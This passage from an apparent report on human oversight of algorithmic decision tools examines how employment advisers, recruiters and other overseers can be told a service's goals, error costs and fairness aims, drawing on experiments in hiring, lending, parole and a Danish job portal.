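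Feedback on outcomes could teach advisers patterns that nobody has written down. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, the typical experiment lasted one session, with no practice and a median of 30 cases, so people had little chance to learn. Feedback was associated with clearly better joint results only when people also had explanations. In three studies with data on each case, people learned over time to follow an AI that outperformed them only if they had informative signals about when to follow it.

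Overseers in public services rarely get feedback of this kind. Before the Allegheny tool, call workers did not learn what became of the families they had screened in or out. An employment adviser who hears that a client found work after a course still can't tell whether he would have found it anyway. She also has too few cases of her own to test the model. If 20 of her clients each have a 20% chance of finding work, anywhere from one to seven could easily find it, so chance alone could lead her to conclude that the model is far too harsh or far too generous. Training can get around this by using old cases from many offices. Advisers would decide each case, then see its outcome and how similar cases turned out.

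### When disclosure backfires

A single high accuracy figure may be the riskiest thing to tell an overseer. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people's reliance on a system varies with both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. An adviser told only that the model is "85% accurate" has good reason to accept its refusals, including its refusals of returning carers, half of which are wrong. Also telling the adviser how accurate the model is for carers would remove that reason.

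Information about a model's weaknesses can provoke algorithm aversion, so training that covers only the model's failures may teach advisers to distrust all of its output. The training should also include cases where the model was right and experienced advisers were wrong.

Overseers can also use a known blind spot to dismiss any score they disagree with. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's lack of context or its emphasis on the past, and seldom changed their decision. Even if both criticisms are true of a model in general, they may not justify departing from a particular family's score.

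## Telling overseers which values the system should serve

An adviser who could fill in everything a model misses would have a perfect forecast for each client. But if three clients wanted a course and her budget covered only one more place, she still wouldn't know whom to help.

| Client | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse worker, aged 30 | Work in five months | Work in two months, lasting a year |
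| The would-be technician, aged 47 | No work for at least two years | Work in 14 months, lasting until she retires |
| A cleaner, aged 24 | Work in six months | Work in six months, at twice the pay |

If the service wants as many people as possible in work within three months, the course should go to the warehouse worker. If it wants jobs that last, the course should go to the would-be technician, and if it wants to raise earnings, to the cleaner.

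A perfect forecast can even help someone discriminate. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who prefers men and hires a woman only if her work would rate at least two points higher than a competing man's. If her work would rate 7 and his 6, an employer with perfect forecasts sees a one-point gap and hires the man. Without forecasts, the employer has to guess, and might hire her after guessing 8 for her and 5 for him. A bad guess could also go against her, but with perfect forecasts she is certain to lose.

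### What an adviser needs to know

Suppose the technician's employment service buys a new model that predicts each client's chance of having a job six months after a course. The service would need to tell its advisers six things about the values behind the recommendations.

| What to convey | What the service might tell its advisers | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | We want people in lasting work that they would not have found alone. | An adviser favours whoever will find a job fastest. |
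| The measured stand-in | The model predicts work six months after the course, because our records show that. | She pays for someone who would have found the same job anyway. |
| The threshold | We normally pay if the chance is above 25%. | She thinks that 30% is a poor chance and refuses. |
| The relative cost of errors | Refusing someone who would succeed is three times as bad as wasting a course. | She treats the two mistakes as equal and refuses too many people. |
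| The fairness aim | We want equal rates for women and men, even at some cost in accuracy. | She "corrects" recommendations that serve this aim. |
| Who decided | The management board set these priorities, and objections go to the head of the service. | She takes the priorities for a quirk of the software, or objects by quietly ignoring them. |

The threshold follows from the relative cost of errors. If a client's chance of success is p, paying for her course risks a wasted course with probability 1 − p, and refusing it risks a missed opportunity with probability p. The two expected losses are equal when

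p = cost of a wasted course / (cost of a wasted course + cost of a missed opportunity)

With costs of 1 and 3, that gives 1/4, or 25%. A fixed budget may force the service to set the threshold higher.

An adviser who knows only the threshold can't adapt it when the costs change. If a college starts offering the same course at half the price, a wasted course costs 0.5 instead of 1, and the threshold should fall to 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. An adviser who knows the costs could work this out, or at least ask whether the old rule still holds.

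Overseers can easily confuse the stand-in with the goal because the software displays only the stand-in. A client who has already accepted a job starting next month might get a score of 90%, and even if that score is accurate, the course would waste money.

### Getting the priorities out of the people who set them

A service has to state its priorities before it can explain them to overseers. Few managers could say how much weight they give to equality between women and men, but most could say which of two results they would prefer. An interviewer can infer an explicit objective from such choices, a method called preference elicitation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies this method to heart transplants.

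For example, an interviewer could show the head of the service the two algorithms from the earlier example. The first gets 60 of every 100 clients into work, with a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women, and the second gets 58 into work, with a gap of 4 points. If she finds them equally good, she would give up two jobs to close six points of the gap, so each point is worth a third of a job. In the formal objective, the gap would have a weight of −1/3. If she prefers the second algorithm, equality matters more to her than that, and the interviewer can ask further questions to narrow down how much more.

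The interviewer should then check the answer with a different pair. Someone who would trade two jobs for six points should also be indifferent between 50 jobs with a gap of 7 points and 49 jobs with a gap of 4. If she strongly prefers one of these, either a single weight doesn't describe what she wants or she hasn't made up her mind.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes a design for exploring such questions safely. People compare the predicted consequences of different goals while the software keeps working towards its current one. They can keep that goal, reject all the alternatives or propose a change with written reasons, and the software adopts a new goal only after the proper decision process has approved it. In the paper's example, a community considers whether an investment should put energy output or land preservation first. In an employment service, this separation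 would prevent a manager's experiments with the settings from changing real recommendations. The paper also includes a warning that people who agree with a computer's model of their preferences may still not understand those preferences.

Advisers don't need the formula that comes out of the interviews, because a sentence like "We would accept two fewer people in work per 100 clients to cut the gap between men and women by six points" contains the same information and is easier to remember.

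### Displays of trade-offs

Another way to convey priorities is to show people the trade-offs between the alternatives. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, using predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They generated a family of models, each of which could be improved on one measure only by making it worse on another. In one setting, moving from the most accurate model to the most equal one cut the disparity in errors between Black and White defendants from 158 to 21 but raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or almost three extra errors for each unit of disparity removed.

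The researchers built two interactive displays with sliders for choosing a model. One showed defendants as dots in four boxes, for the two kinds of correct prediction and the two kinds of error, and the other gave the same numbers in sentences. The analysis covered 286 members of the public, about a third of whom saw no display.

| Display | Correct answers about trade-offs |
|---|---|
| None | 36.7% |
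| Dots in boxes | 55.8% |
| Text | 65.6% |

These improvements are substantial, but only two questions were about trade-offs, and participants could consult the display while answering. All three groups rated their own understanding about equally, so those without a display didn't realise how much they were missing. A service may therefore learn very little by asking its advisers whether they understand its priorities.

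Participants who used the sliders chose very different models. When they had to choose between accuracy and equality, 21.8% chose the smallest possible disparity, 16.8% chose the fewest possible errors, and the rest chose something in between. The displays also changed how much 47.4% of participants trusted the predictions, raising trust about as often as they lowered it. One person trusted the algorithm less after seeing that its settings could produce "almost any type of results desired by researchers".

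Yu and colleagues tested how people choose a model, a task that belongs to the head of a service. An adviser given the same sliders might reasonably conclude that the choice was hers. It would probably be better to show advisers the range of options with the service's choice marked and explained. They would then see that the service knew how much accuracy it would lose by equalizing the rates and chose to accept that loss.

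### Sample cases

Advisers can find it hard to apply written priorities to the person in front of them. Sample cases can help, especially if they include some where the recommendation looks wrong but the adviser should not override it.

| Case | What the service wants | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A client with a 20% score has a job offer that depends on finishing the course. | Override and pay | The offer makes lasting work much likelier than the model could know. |
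| A client with a 90% score has already accepted a job that starts next month. | Override and refuse | The score counts work that she would have without the course. |
| The model recommends a woman whose score is slightly lower than that of a man it passed over. | Follow the recommendation | The service accepts such differences in order to offer courses at equal rates. |

Social workers in Colorado learned what their model left out by practising on training cases about families whose scores were misleading. The first case above also teaches what the model leaves out, but the other two teach what the service wants. An adviser could know every input to the model and still get the third case wrong.

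### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied what happened when professionals learned that their software might discriminate. Its experiment included 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers wanted the decisions to have real consequences, so they first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which served as the job, and decided how much of an imaginary loan to repay. A loan of 100 points would become 300, and the applicant could return any amount to the lender, including nothing.

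Gaudeul and colleagues used these results to train two kinds of model. A "generic" model predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic models were right about 91 to 92% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%. However, they had no separate test data and warn that the models may do less well on new applicants.

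Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the people they chose added up more sums or repaid more money. One group had no software, one had the fair system and one had the generic system.

Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those with software then saw its priorities in the same format. For example, the generic hiring system preferred men and Germans, giving gender high importance and nationality low importance. The researchers told participants with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair system that relying on it would ensure that they didn't. They then asked a question to check whether participants had understood this. For every applicant, the screen showed an overall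 grade and a grade from "− −" to "+ +" for each characteristic the system used, with the characteristic grades based on the attribution method LIME.

| | No software | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Average repayment from the bankers' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repayment if they had followed the system | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Average sums by the people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
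| Sums if they had followed the system | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals followed the two systems equally, but hardly at all. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both groups would have done better by following their system, and neither did noticeably better than the people without one.

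Even this weak influence affected who was chosen. Without software, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The generic system shifted choices towards men and further towards Germans.

The researchers' accounts differ on how much the generic system shifted the choice between men and women. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the system turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the longer report describe a weaker preference for women overall, with a clear reversal among male professionals. In both accounts, overseers who knew that the system favoured men did not cancel out its effect.

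Before seeing any software, only 17% of the professionals had called gender irrelevant. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one. The fair system didn't make people discriminate more precisely, which is mildly reassuring about the employer in the earlier example, but it also didn't make them discriminate less according to their own tastes.

### What the professionals had been told, and what they asked for

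The experiment can't show whether telling people about discrimination has any effect, because everyone with the generic system got the warning and there was no group without it for comparison. Perhaps the warning did nothing, or perhaps people would have followed the generic system more often without it.

The warning also described only the software. Nobody told the professionals that their employer valued equal treatment, or how much performance it would give up to get it. They knew only that they would earn more by picking applicants who performed well, and the generic, discriminatory system was better at predicting performance. A banker who took the payment rule as the goal could reasonably have followed that system more than the fair one.

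Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that an employer's wishes would have mattered. The interviewees saw their role as representing the employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines, even where they conflicted with their own view of fairness. One asked whose perspective he was supposed to take and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

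The interviewees thought they were better than the software at judging an individual's situation, and particularly an interview. They wanted to find out how their decisions had turned out and asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, also calls for clear guidelines on when and how to override. Without such guidelines, a banker who is warned that the software may discriminate has a reason to distrust a recommendation but doesn't know which applicant the bank would want him to choose instead.

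### Showing bias beside each recommendation

A smaller experiment showed people information about bias on screen as they made decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no expertise to grant or deny parole. Half of the participants were Black and half White, and half of each group were women.

The candidates came from real criminal records, which the researchers altered so that the same histories appeared equally often for Black and White men and women. Any difference in how participants treated these groups therefore had no basis in the records. Everyone took part in three conditions, in varying order:

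- Alone, with eight decisions.
- With an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, for 16 decisions.
- With a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, for 32 decisions. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

The recommendations were simulated and were right exactly half the time, so they contained no useful information. A random number generator produced the charts, half showing high bias and half low, so a high-bias chart didn't mean that the recommendation beside it was more biased than the others.

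The researchers measured fairness as the gap between each participant's results for Black and White candidates, and between their results for men and women. The gaps got smaller from one condition to the next. Seven of the ten fairness measures differed significantly across the three conditions after a correction for multiple tests.

It is much less clear how much of this was due to the charts. Daish and colleagues say in their abstract that the charts "marginally" improved fairness compared with recommendations alone, but in their conclusion they call decisions made with the charts "significantly" fairer than those made with either unexplained AI or no AI. The weaker wording fits better, because they compare fairness across all three conditions together and report no separate test between the two AI conditions.

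The unequal number of decisions is a more serious problem. A participant who decides alone judges only four Black and four White candidates. If she gets three of one group right and two of the other, the gap is 25 percentage points, even if she has no bias. Such accidental gaps shrink as people make more decisions. The last column below shows the average gap that chance would produce if unbiased people judged each candidate with a 60% chance of being right, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy.

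| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Chance alone would produce a decline about as large as the one observed. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found that having unequal numbers of decisions across conditions had no significant effect, but the similarity between the two declines is hard to dismiss. Gaps by sex also shrank as much as gaps by race, although the charts covered only ethnic bias. An experiment with the same number of decisions in every condition would settle the question.

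Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The average share of each participant's parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% when participants decided alone to 53.5% with recommendations and 62.8% with charts, which the researchers count as a benefit. But half of the candidates reoffended, and participants deciding alone judged about 60% of candidates correctly, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The per-person average can be as low as 45.3% only because someone who made a single denial and got it wrong counts as 0%. Such extreme results are rarer with 32 decisions, so the design may also explain part of this improvement.

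The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and they made the software harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. After watching a short video on reading the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. A service that wants advisers to use such charts would need to train them more thoroughly or find a simpler design.

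### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

A feature attribution could in principle expose discrimination directly. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, men received a better grade on the generic system's screen because of their gender. The professionals rated the generic and fair systems as equally fair despite the grades, the table of priorities and the explicit warning.

More explanation can make an unfair model look better. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made eight predictions with the help of a discriminatory model. Those who saw the most explanatory material followed 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3% in the other conditions. People were most likely to rate the model as fair in the two conditions with the most explanation. Seeing so much detail may lead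 people to assume that somebody has checked the model carefully.

Prior knowledge also matters. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased system. An adviser who has never considered why women's records contain more career breaks may see a deduction for a career break as neutral.

Attributions can also miss discrimination altogether. A model that doesn't use sex as an input will always show a weight of zero for it. But it may mark down part-time work, and if more women than men have worked part-time, women's scores will be lower on average. In each client's file, the adviser would see only a deduction for part-time work.

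Even someone who notices discrimination may not feel responsible for it. Research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, which Gaudeul and colleagues also discuss, found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, possibly because they hold whoever told them to use it responsible.

### How a score can change the overseer's priorities

Even if an organisation doesn't state its goals, giving overseers a score may influence what they care about. In earlier work, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen found that seeing a risk score can change both how high people think the risk is and how they weigh it in their decisions.

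Suppose an adviser used to refuse a course when she thought there was an 80% chance that it would be wasted. Her service then introduces software that shows this chance in large type for every client. Her estimates may become more accurate, but the prominent display may also lead her to start refusing at 70%. She would then refuse courses to clients between 70% and 80%, though nobody had decided to change the policy.

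A service could reduce this danger by displaying what a client stands to gain next to the risk. Reminding advisers how much worse one kind of error is than the other might also help, because an adviser who knows that a missed opportunity is three times as bad as a wasted course can weigh that against the displayed risk.

### Knowing the values and following them

Telling overseers which values the system should serve is necessary when neither the facts of a case nor the recommendations reveal them, as with the three clients who wanted the same course, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself. The Swiss caseworkers who put their clients' personal situations ahead of rapid reintegration might not change their minds if they reread the law, and the European professionals kept their own preferences with both systems.

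Theories of what to show an overseer often set this difficulty aside. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* assumes that the designer and the decision-maker want the same thing. In its model, "sophisticated" people consider why the software has highlighted a particular fact, while "naive" people take the highlighted facts at face value. A service that hints at its priorities by highlighting certain facts would rely on advisers being sophisticated, when it could simply state them.

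Neither the lending and hiring experiment nor the parole experiment tested such a statement. To test one directly, researchers could give all advisers the same software and comparable clients, but tell only half the advisers the service's goals, how serious it considers each type of error, and its fairness aim, with sample cases. They could then compare how often each group overrode recommendations that served those aims, and whether women and men received courses at the rates the service wanted.

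The interviews give some reason to expect that telling overseers these values would make a difference, because the professionals took their employer's wishes seriously. The same loyalty would lead them to carry out an unfair instruction, so it helps only if the organisation's aims are lawful and defensible. For such an organisation, "this system may discriminate by sex" is probably too weak. If it instead says "we want women and men to receive courses at equal rates, and this is what we will give up to achieve it", an adviser knows what her employer expects of her and can object openly if she disagrees.

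## Showing the combined effect of many overseers' decisions

An adviser may know that her service aims for equal rates for women and men, but she sees only her own clients. Even if every adviser treats their clients even-handedly, the service as a whole can miss that aim.

### Two even-handed offices

Suppose a service has two offices, each with 100 clients who want a course.

| Office | Women approved | Men approved |
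|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both | 18 of 100 (18%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Neither office favours men. The overall gap of 24 percentage points arises because most of the women go to the office that approves few courses. When every office approves women and men at the same rate, the overall gap is

women's rate − men's rate = sum over offices of [ (office's share of all women − its share of all men) × its approval rate ]

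Here the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 50 = −24 points. It disappears if both offices have the same approval rate, or if women and men are spread across them in the same way. No adviser controls either of these, but the head of the service could move 20 courses from office B to office A. Both offices would then approve 30% of their clients, and 30 women and 30 men would get a course.

Whether the service should do so depends on why the rates differ. If office B is near a laboratory that hires people who finish the course, its clients may have better prospects. If the rates differ only because office B has money left over from last year, the gap is much harder to defend.

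Totals can also be equal when individual offices treat women and men unequally. Suppose office A approved 25% of women and 50% of men, while office B approved 50% of women and 25% of men. Overall, 30 women and 30 men would get a course, although each office approved one sex at twice the rate of the other. In their parole experiment, Daish and colleagues measured the size of each participant's gap regardless of its direction, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average.

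Both results hold more generally in federated learning, where separate sites, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that neither fairness at every site nor fairness overall guarantees the other. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore sets one limit for the overall gap and another for the gap at each site, and looks for a predictor that meets them all. An employment service could set similar limits, but it would need looser ones for small offices, because with only 20 women at office B, a single course changes their rate by five percentage points.

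### The simulation with several overseers

Tschiatschek and colleagues looked for the same problem in their housing data. They divided the areas into two groups by the racial feature, as if each group had different overseers. They trained classifiers on 80% of the records and compared three strategies on the rest. A larger penalty means the areas with favourable decisions differed more from the average.

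| Strategy | Racial penalty | Tax-rate penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the strategic decision-maker's goals for the whole population | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Correct some decisions to match recorded outcomes | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Pursue the same goals separately within each group | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

The figures reported by Tschiatschek and colleagues don't establish their claim that the whole-population strategy is the best trade-off. Pursuing the goals separately led to a lower racial penalty and higher accuracy, and did worse only on the tax rate. With the weights from their other simulations, 0.5 for race and 0.25 for tax, the penalties total 3.94 for the separate strategy and 4.18 for the whole-population one, a difference well within the margin of error.

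A bigger problem is that the three strategies were right only 45 to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be, since the labels divide the areas at the median. Classifiers this inaccurate are a weak basis for conclusions about overseers who know their districts. The example of the two offices is better evidence that local information is not enough, because it relies only on arithmetic.

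### Running totals for overseers

Tschiatschek and colleagues propose giving overseers statistics on the decisions made so far across the organisation, with suggestions for using them. They did not test this on people.

Experiments on hiring suggest that people choose differently when they see a set of decisions together. In *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020) asked 500 people to imagine hiring for a technology company with five vacancies. Some filled one vacancy and others filled all five, with the same candidates for each job. People filling one vacancy chose a woman 7.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for people filling all five. The researchers attribute the difference to attention, because diversity is a property of a group and people easily overlook it when choosing one person.

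The effect may not extend to other characteristics. Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli found in *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* that making several choices at once did not increase age diversity. Participants in Chang and colleagues' hiring experiment chose people for imaginary jobs, without an algorithm. They also saw only their own choices, whereas an adviser looking at a national total would see mostly other people's decisions.

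Totals across overseers are still needed even if each overseer is trained to be fairer. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) used a model trained for fairness to teach people to make fairer decisions. The guidance encouraged people to adjust their criteria, but some improved more than others, so the combined result would still depend on who decided the most cases.

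The advice that comes with the totals matters. Suppose an adviser in office B learns that 18% of women and 42% of men have received courses. Her own rates are equal, so she can only reduce the gap by treating her clients unequally. If she starts refusing men, a man who would have got a course in January will be refused in June because of what happened to other people, though nothing about him has changed.

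Any fixed budget makes one person's outcome depend to some extent on decisions about others, but competing for a place on the basis of one's prospects is different from losing it because too many people of the same sex have already been approved.

In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an admissions process that used totals of this kind. Harvard's admissions committee discussed the racial breakdown of applicants at the start of its deliberations, and it learned the breakdown of the tentatively admitted class before making the final cuts. The list of students it might cut included four facts about each one, including race. The court held the programme unlawful, partly because places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others. It still allowed universities to consider an applicant's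 account of how race had affected her life, if she tied it to a particular strength of character or ability.

The ruling applies to race in American university admissions, so it doesn't settle what a European employment service may do about sex. But it illustrates the danger of showing people totals just before they make final choices about individuals.

A service can avoid much of this danger by using totals to change rules and budgets, or to prompt advisers to check all their refusals more carefully. It might tell office B, "Women are getting fewer courses overall because office A has too few places. We are moving places there from March. Please keep applying the same standard to every client." The adviser would then know about the problem and know not to try to correct it through her own clients.

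### Learning from overrides

The head of the service needs to know what advisers do with the recommendations. The service should track the override rate and also count overrides by direction and by group. Suppose an office overrides 20 recommendations for women and 20 for men. For the men, it changes 15 refusals to approvals and 5 approvals to refusals, and for the women it does the reverse. The override counts are equal, but overall the men gain ten courses and the women lose ten.

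*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) cites an earlier study which found that Kentucky judges overrode a risk tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Racial disparities in initial bail decisions increased after the courts began using the tool.

Tschiatschek and colleagues go further and suggest inferring an overseer's values from her decisions. The service could then compare these values with its own and instruct her accordingly. This is difficult because, in their own simulation, many different priorities led to almost the same decisions. The overseer may also have acted on facts outside the database. If an adviser keeps moving parents from group C to group B, she may favour parents, or she may have learned that each of them had just arranged childcare. Both explanations fit the record,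 so the service should ask her before concluding anything. Tschiatschek and colleagues also recommend interviews when overseers change many decisions.

### Preparing for the worst pattern of overrides

A service has no overrides to study before it introduces an algorithm, but Ge and colleagues show how it can still compare the possible results. In the table below, advisers without an algorithm approve 30% of the women and 50% of the men who would gain from a course. The service can choose between two algorithms, both of which treat women and men equally.

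| Advisers follow the algorithm for | Generous algorithm (60% of each) | Moderate algorithm (40% of each) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Women 30%, men 50% | Women 30%, men 50% |
| Everyone | Women 60%, men 60% | Women 40%, men 40% |
| Men only | Women 30%, men 60% | Women 30%, men 40% |
| Women only | Women 60%, men 50% | Women 40%, men 50% |

The generous algorithm could widen the gap from 20 points to 30, while the moderate one can't widen it. A display like this would show the head of the service the worst case for each option. It would also show that the moderate algorithm, though safer, offers fewer courses to people who would gain from them.

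Ge and colleagues prove that an algorithm is guaranteed not to widen the gap between the groups, whichever recommendations overseers follow, if and only if it meets three conditions. The gap in its own recommendations must be no larger than the existing one. For every type of client, it must be at least as generous to the disadvantaged group as the overseers already are, and no more generous to the advantaged group. In some settings, no algorithm can meet these conditions while also treating the groups equally when used alone and making better decisions than the overseers do alone.

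They tested the idea on sentencing records from Virginia. For each judge, they used overrides of older sentencing guidelines to estimate how the judge would decide without a risk tool. They then simulated the results of different algorithms for 170 judges. An algorithm designed only for accuracy widened the racial gap for 54% of the judges, and one that was fair by itself widened it for 14%. The algorithm designed to meet the three conditions widened it for only two judges, by a negligible amount.

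These results come from simulations, which assume that judges would follow a new tool in the same pattern as the old one. The guarantee holds without that assumption, but it depends on a good estimate of how people decide alone. If the estimated approval rates are wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the gap could still grow by up to 20 points. The model assumes that people follow the recommendation, keep to their old decision or choose something in between. It does not cover a judge who reacts against the tool by becoming harsher than before.

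### Forecasting effects over several years

A service can also forecast the combined effect of its advisers' decisions over several years. Suppose 1,000 of its clients are hard to place. Each year, 8 to 12% of those still out of work find a job if advisers pass them over for easier clients, compared with 12 to 18% if advisers give them more courses.

| What advisers do | Still out of work after 1 year | Still out of work after 5 years |
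|---|---|---|
| Pass over hard-to-place clients | 880–920 | 528–659 |
| Give them more courses | 820–880 | 371–528 |

This could show an adviser who wants quick results why the service pays for slower ones. But small differences in the yearly rate compound, so the ranges widen from 40 and 60 people to 131 and 157, which a single line for each policy would not show.

The example also assumes that the yearly rates stay constant. They may fall the longer people are out of work, and a recession or a new law could change all the figures. A recession would probably raise unemployment under both policies, so the difference between them may be easier to forecast than either total. The service should publish its old forecasts beside the actual results so that advisers can judge how much to trust new ones.

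### Measuring each stage at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) measured the combined effect of real overseers' decisions at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, software has suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can choose from these suggestions and then search for more people, or skip the suggestions and only search. The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

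The measure is the percentage of women's CVs selected divided by the percentage of men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Kaya and Bogers call it conditional demographic parity, which normally compares people with similar qualifications. But for the main results they compared everyone whose CV was online, so the measure is in effect ordinary demographic parity.

| Who selected the candidates | Average ratio |
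|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone, skipping the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters using the suggestions, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the algorithm's list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from the later search | 0.876 |

The figure for the algorithm alone covers its top suggestions for each vacancy, equal in number to the candidates the recruiter contacted. Women were under-represented at every stage, but less so where recruiters were involved. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combined effect of recruiter and algorithm was greater than the sum of their separate effects, since recruiters' searches had a better gender ratio after they had seen the algorithm's suggestions than when they searched without them.

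The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm's list. Recruiters chose when to skip the suggestions, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. For the vacancies where they used the suggestions, the algorithm's ratio was 0.710. Since its average for all vacancies was 0.699, it must have been around 0.68 for the ones they skipped. Differences between the vacancies could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. They can't explain the rise from 0.710 to 0.791, which compares the algorithm's top suggestions with the recruiters' choices from its list for the same vacancies.

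How the recruiters achieved this is unclear. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from them, although they could sometimes have guessed a candidate's gender from the career history. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention led to fairer choices, since the ratio was higher among the CVs that recruiters opened than among those they saw, and higher still among the people they contacted. They did not test whether showing recruiters these ratios would change their choices.

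Measuring the stages separately can show an organisation where to intervene. An organisation with only the single figure of 0.854 would not have known that the algorithm's list was lowering the result. It would also have learned little by checking recruiters one by one, because differences between them accounted for only 2.7% of the variation.

The overall ratio also hides large differences between occupations. Adjusting for the number of men's and women's CVs in each field, recruiters contacted female medical secretaries 2.43 times as often as male ones, but female electricians only 0.59 times as often as male ones. Jobindex could therefore bring its overall ratio closer to 1 by contacting even more women about secretarial jobs, without contacting any more female electricians.

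## Fitting explanations to the role and the person

Designers can fit explanations to a person's role, expertise or individual needs. Jobindex's overall gender ratio is useful to a manager but doesn't help a recruiter choose between two electricians, so designers can give managers totals and recruiters facts about candidates. They can also give a newcomer more help than a colleague with 20 years' experience, or show each person whatever has helped her before. The case for fitting explanations to roles rests mainly on analysing what each job involves, while most of the experiments on tailoring concern expertise and individuals.

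### Finding out what a role needs

A quick way to start is with a list of questions people ask about AI systems. The best-known list, the XAI Question Bank, collects questions from AI developers and designers. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, took six kinds of question from it: how the model works in general, why it gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would change the result, what would leave it the same, and what would happen if a certain fact were different. They matched each question to explanation methods, such as feature attribution for "why".

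A service could go through a list like this with its caseworkers and cross out the questions they don't need. But all six questions are about the model, not what the service is trying to achieve.

Interviews can uncover questions that the list lacks. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to vote on whether to adopt an algorithmic system, either the Austrian AMS algorithm or a health wristband for elderly people. They recruited the participants from a job agency and a housing complex for mostly retired people. Participants could question a researcher freely for 15 minutes, then for another 15 with a shortened Question Bank. Those who thought the risks were high particularly wanted to know why an organisation had introduced the system and what it was meant to achieve.

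These participants represented the people such systems affect, so the study can't show what caseworkers need. But a service could use the same procedure with its caseworkers. The service shouldn't rely only on what they ask for, because some participants couldn't say why their understanding still felt incomplete.

Task analysis avoids that problem by starting from the work. The analyst writes down what the person has to achieve, breaks it into smaller decisions and lists the information each decision requires. A caseworker has to decide whether the recorded facts are right, whether an unrecorded fact matters, which support best serves the service's priorities and what to tell the client. Information that would affect none of these decisions, such as the full regression formula, does not need to appear on her screen.

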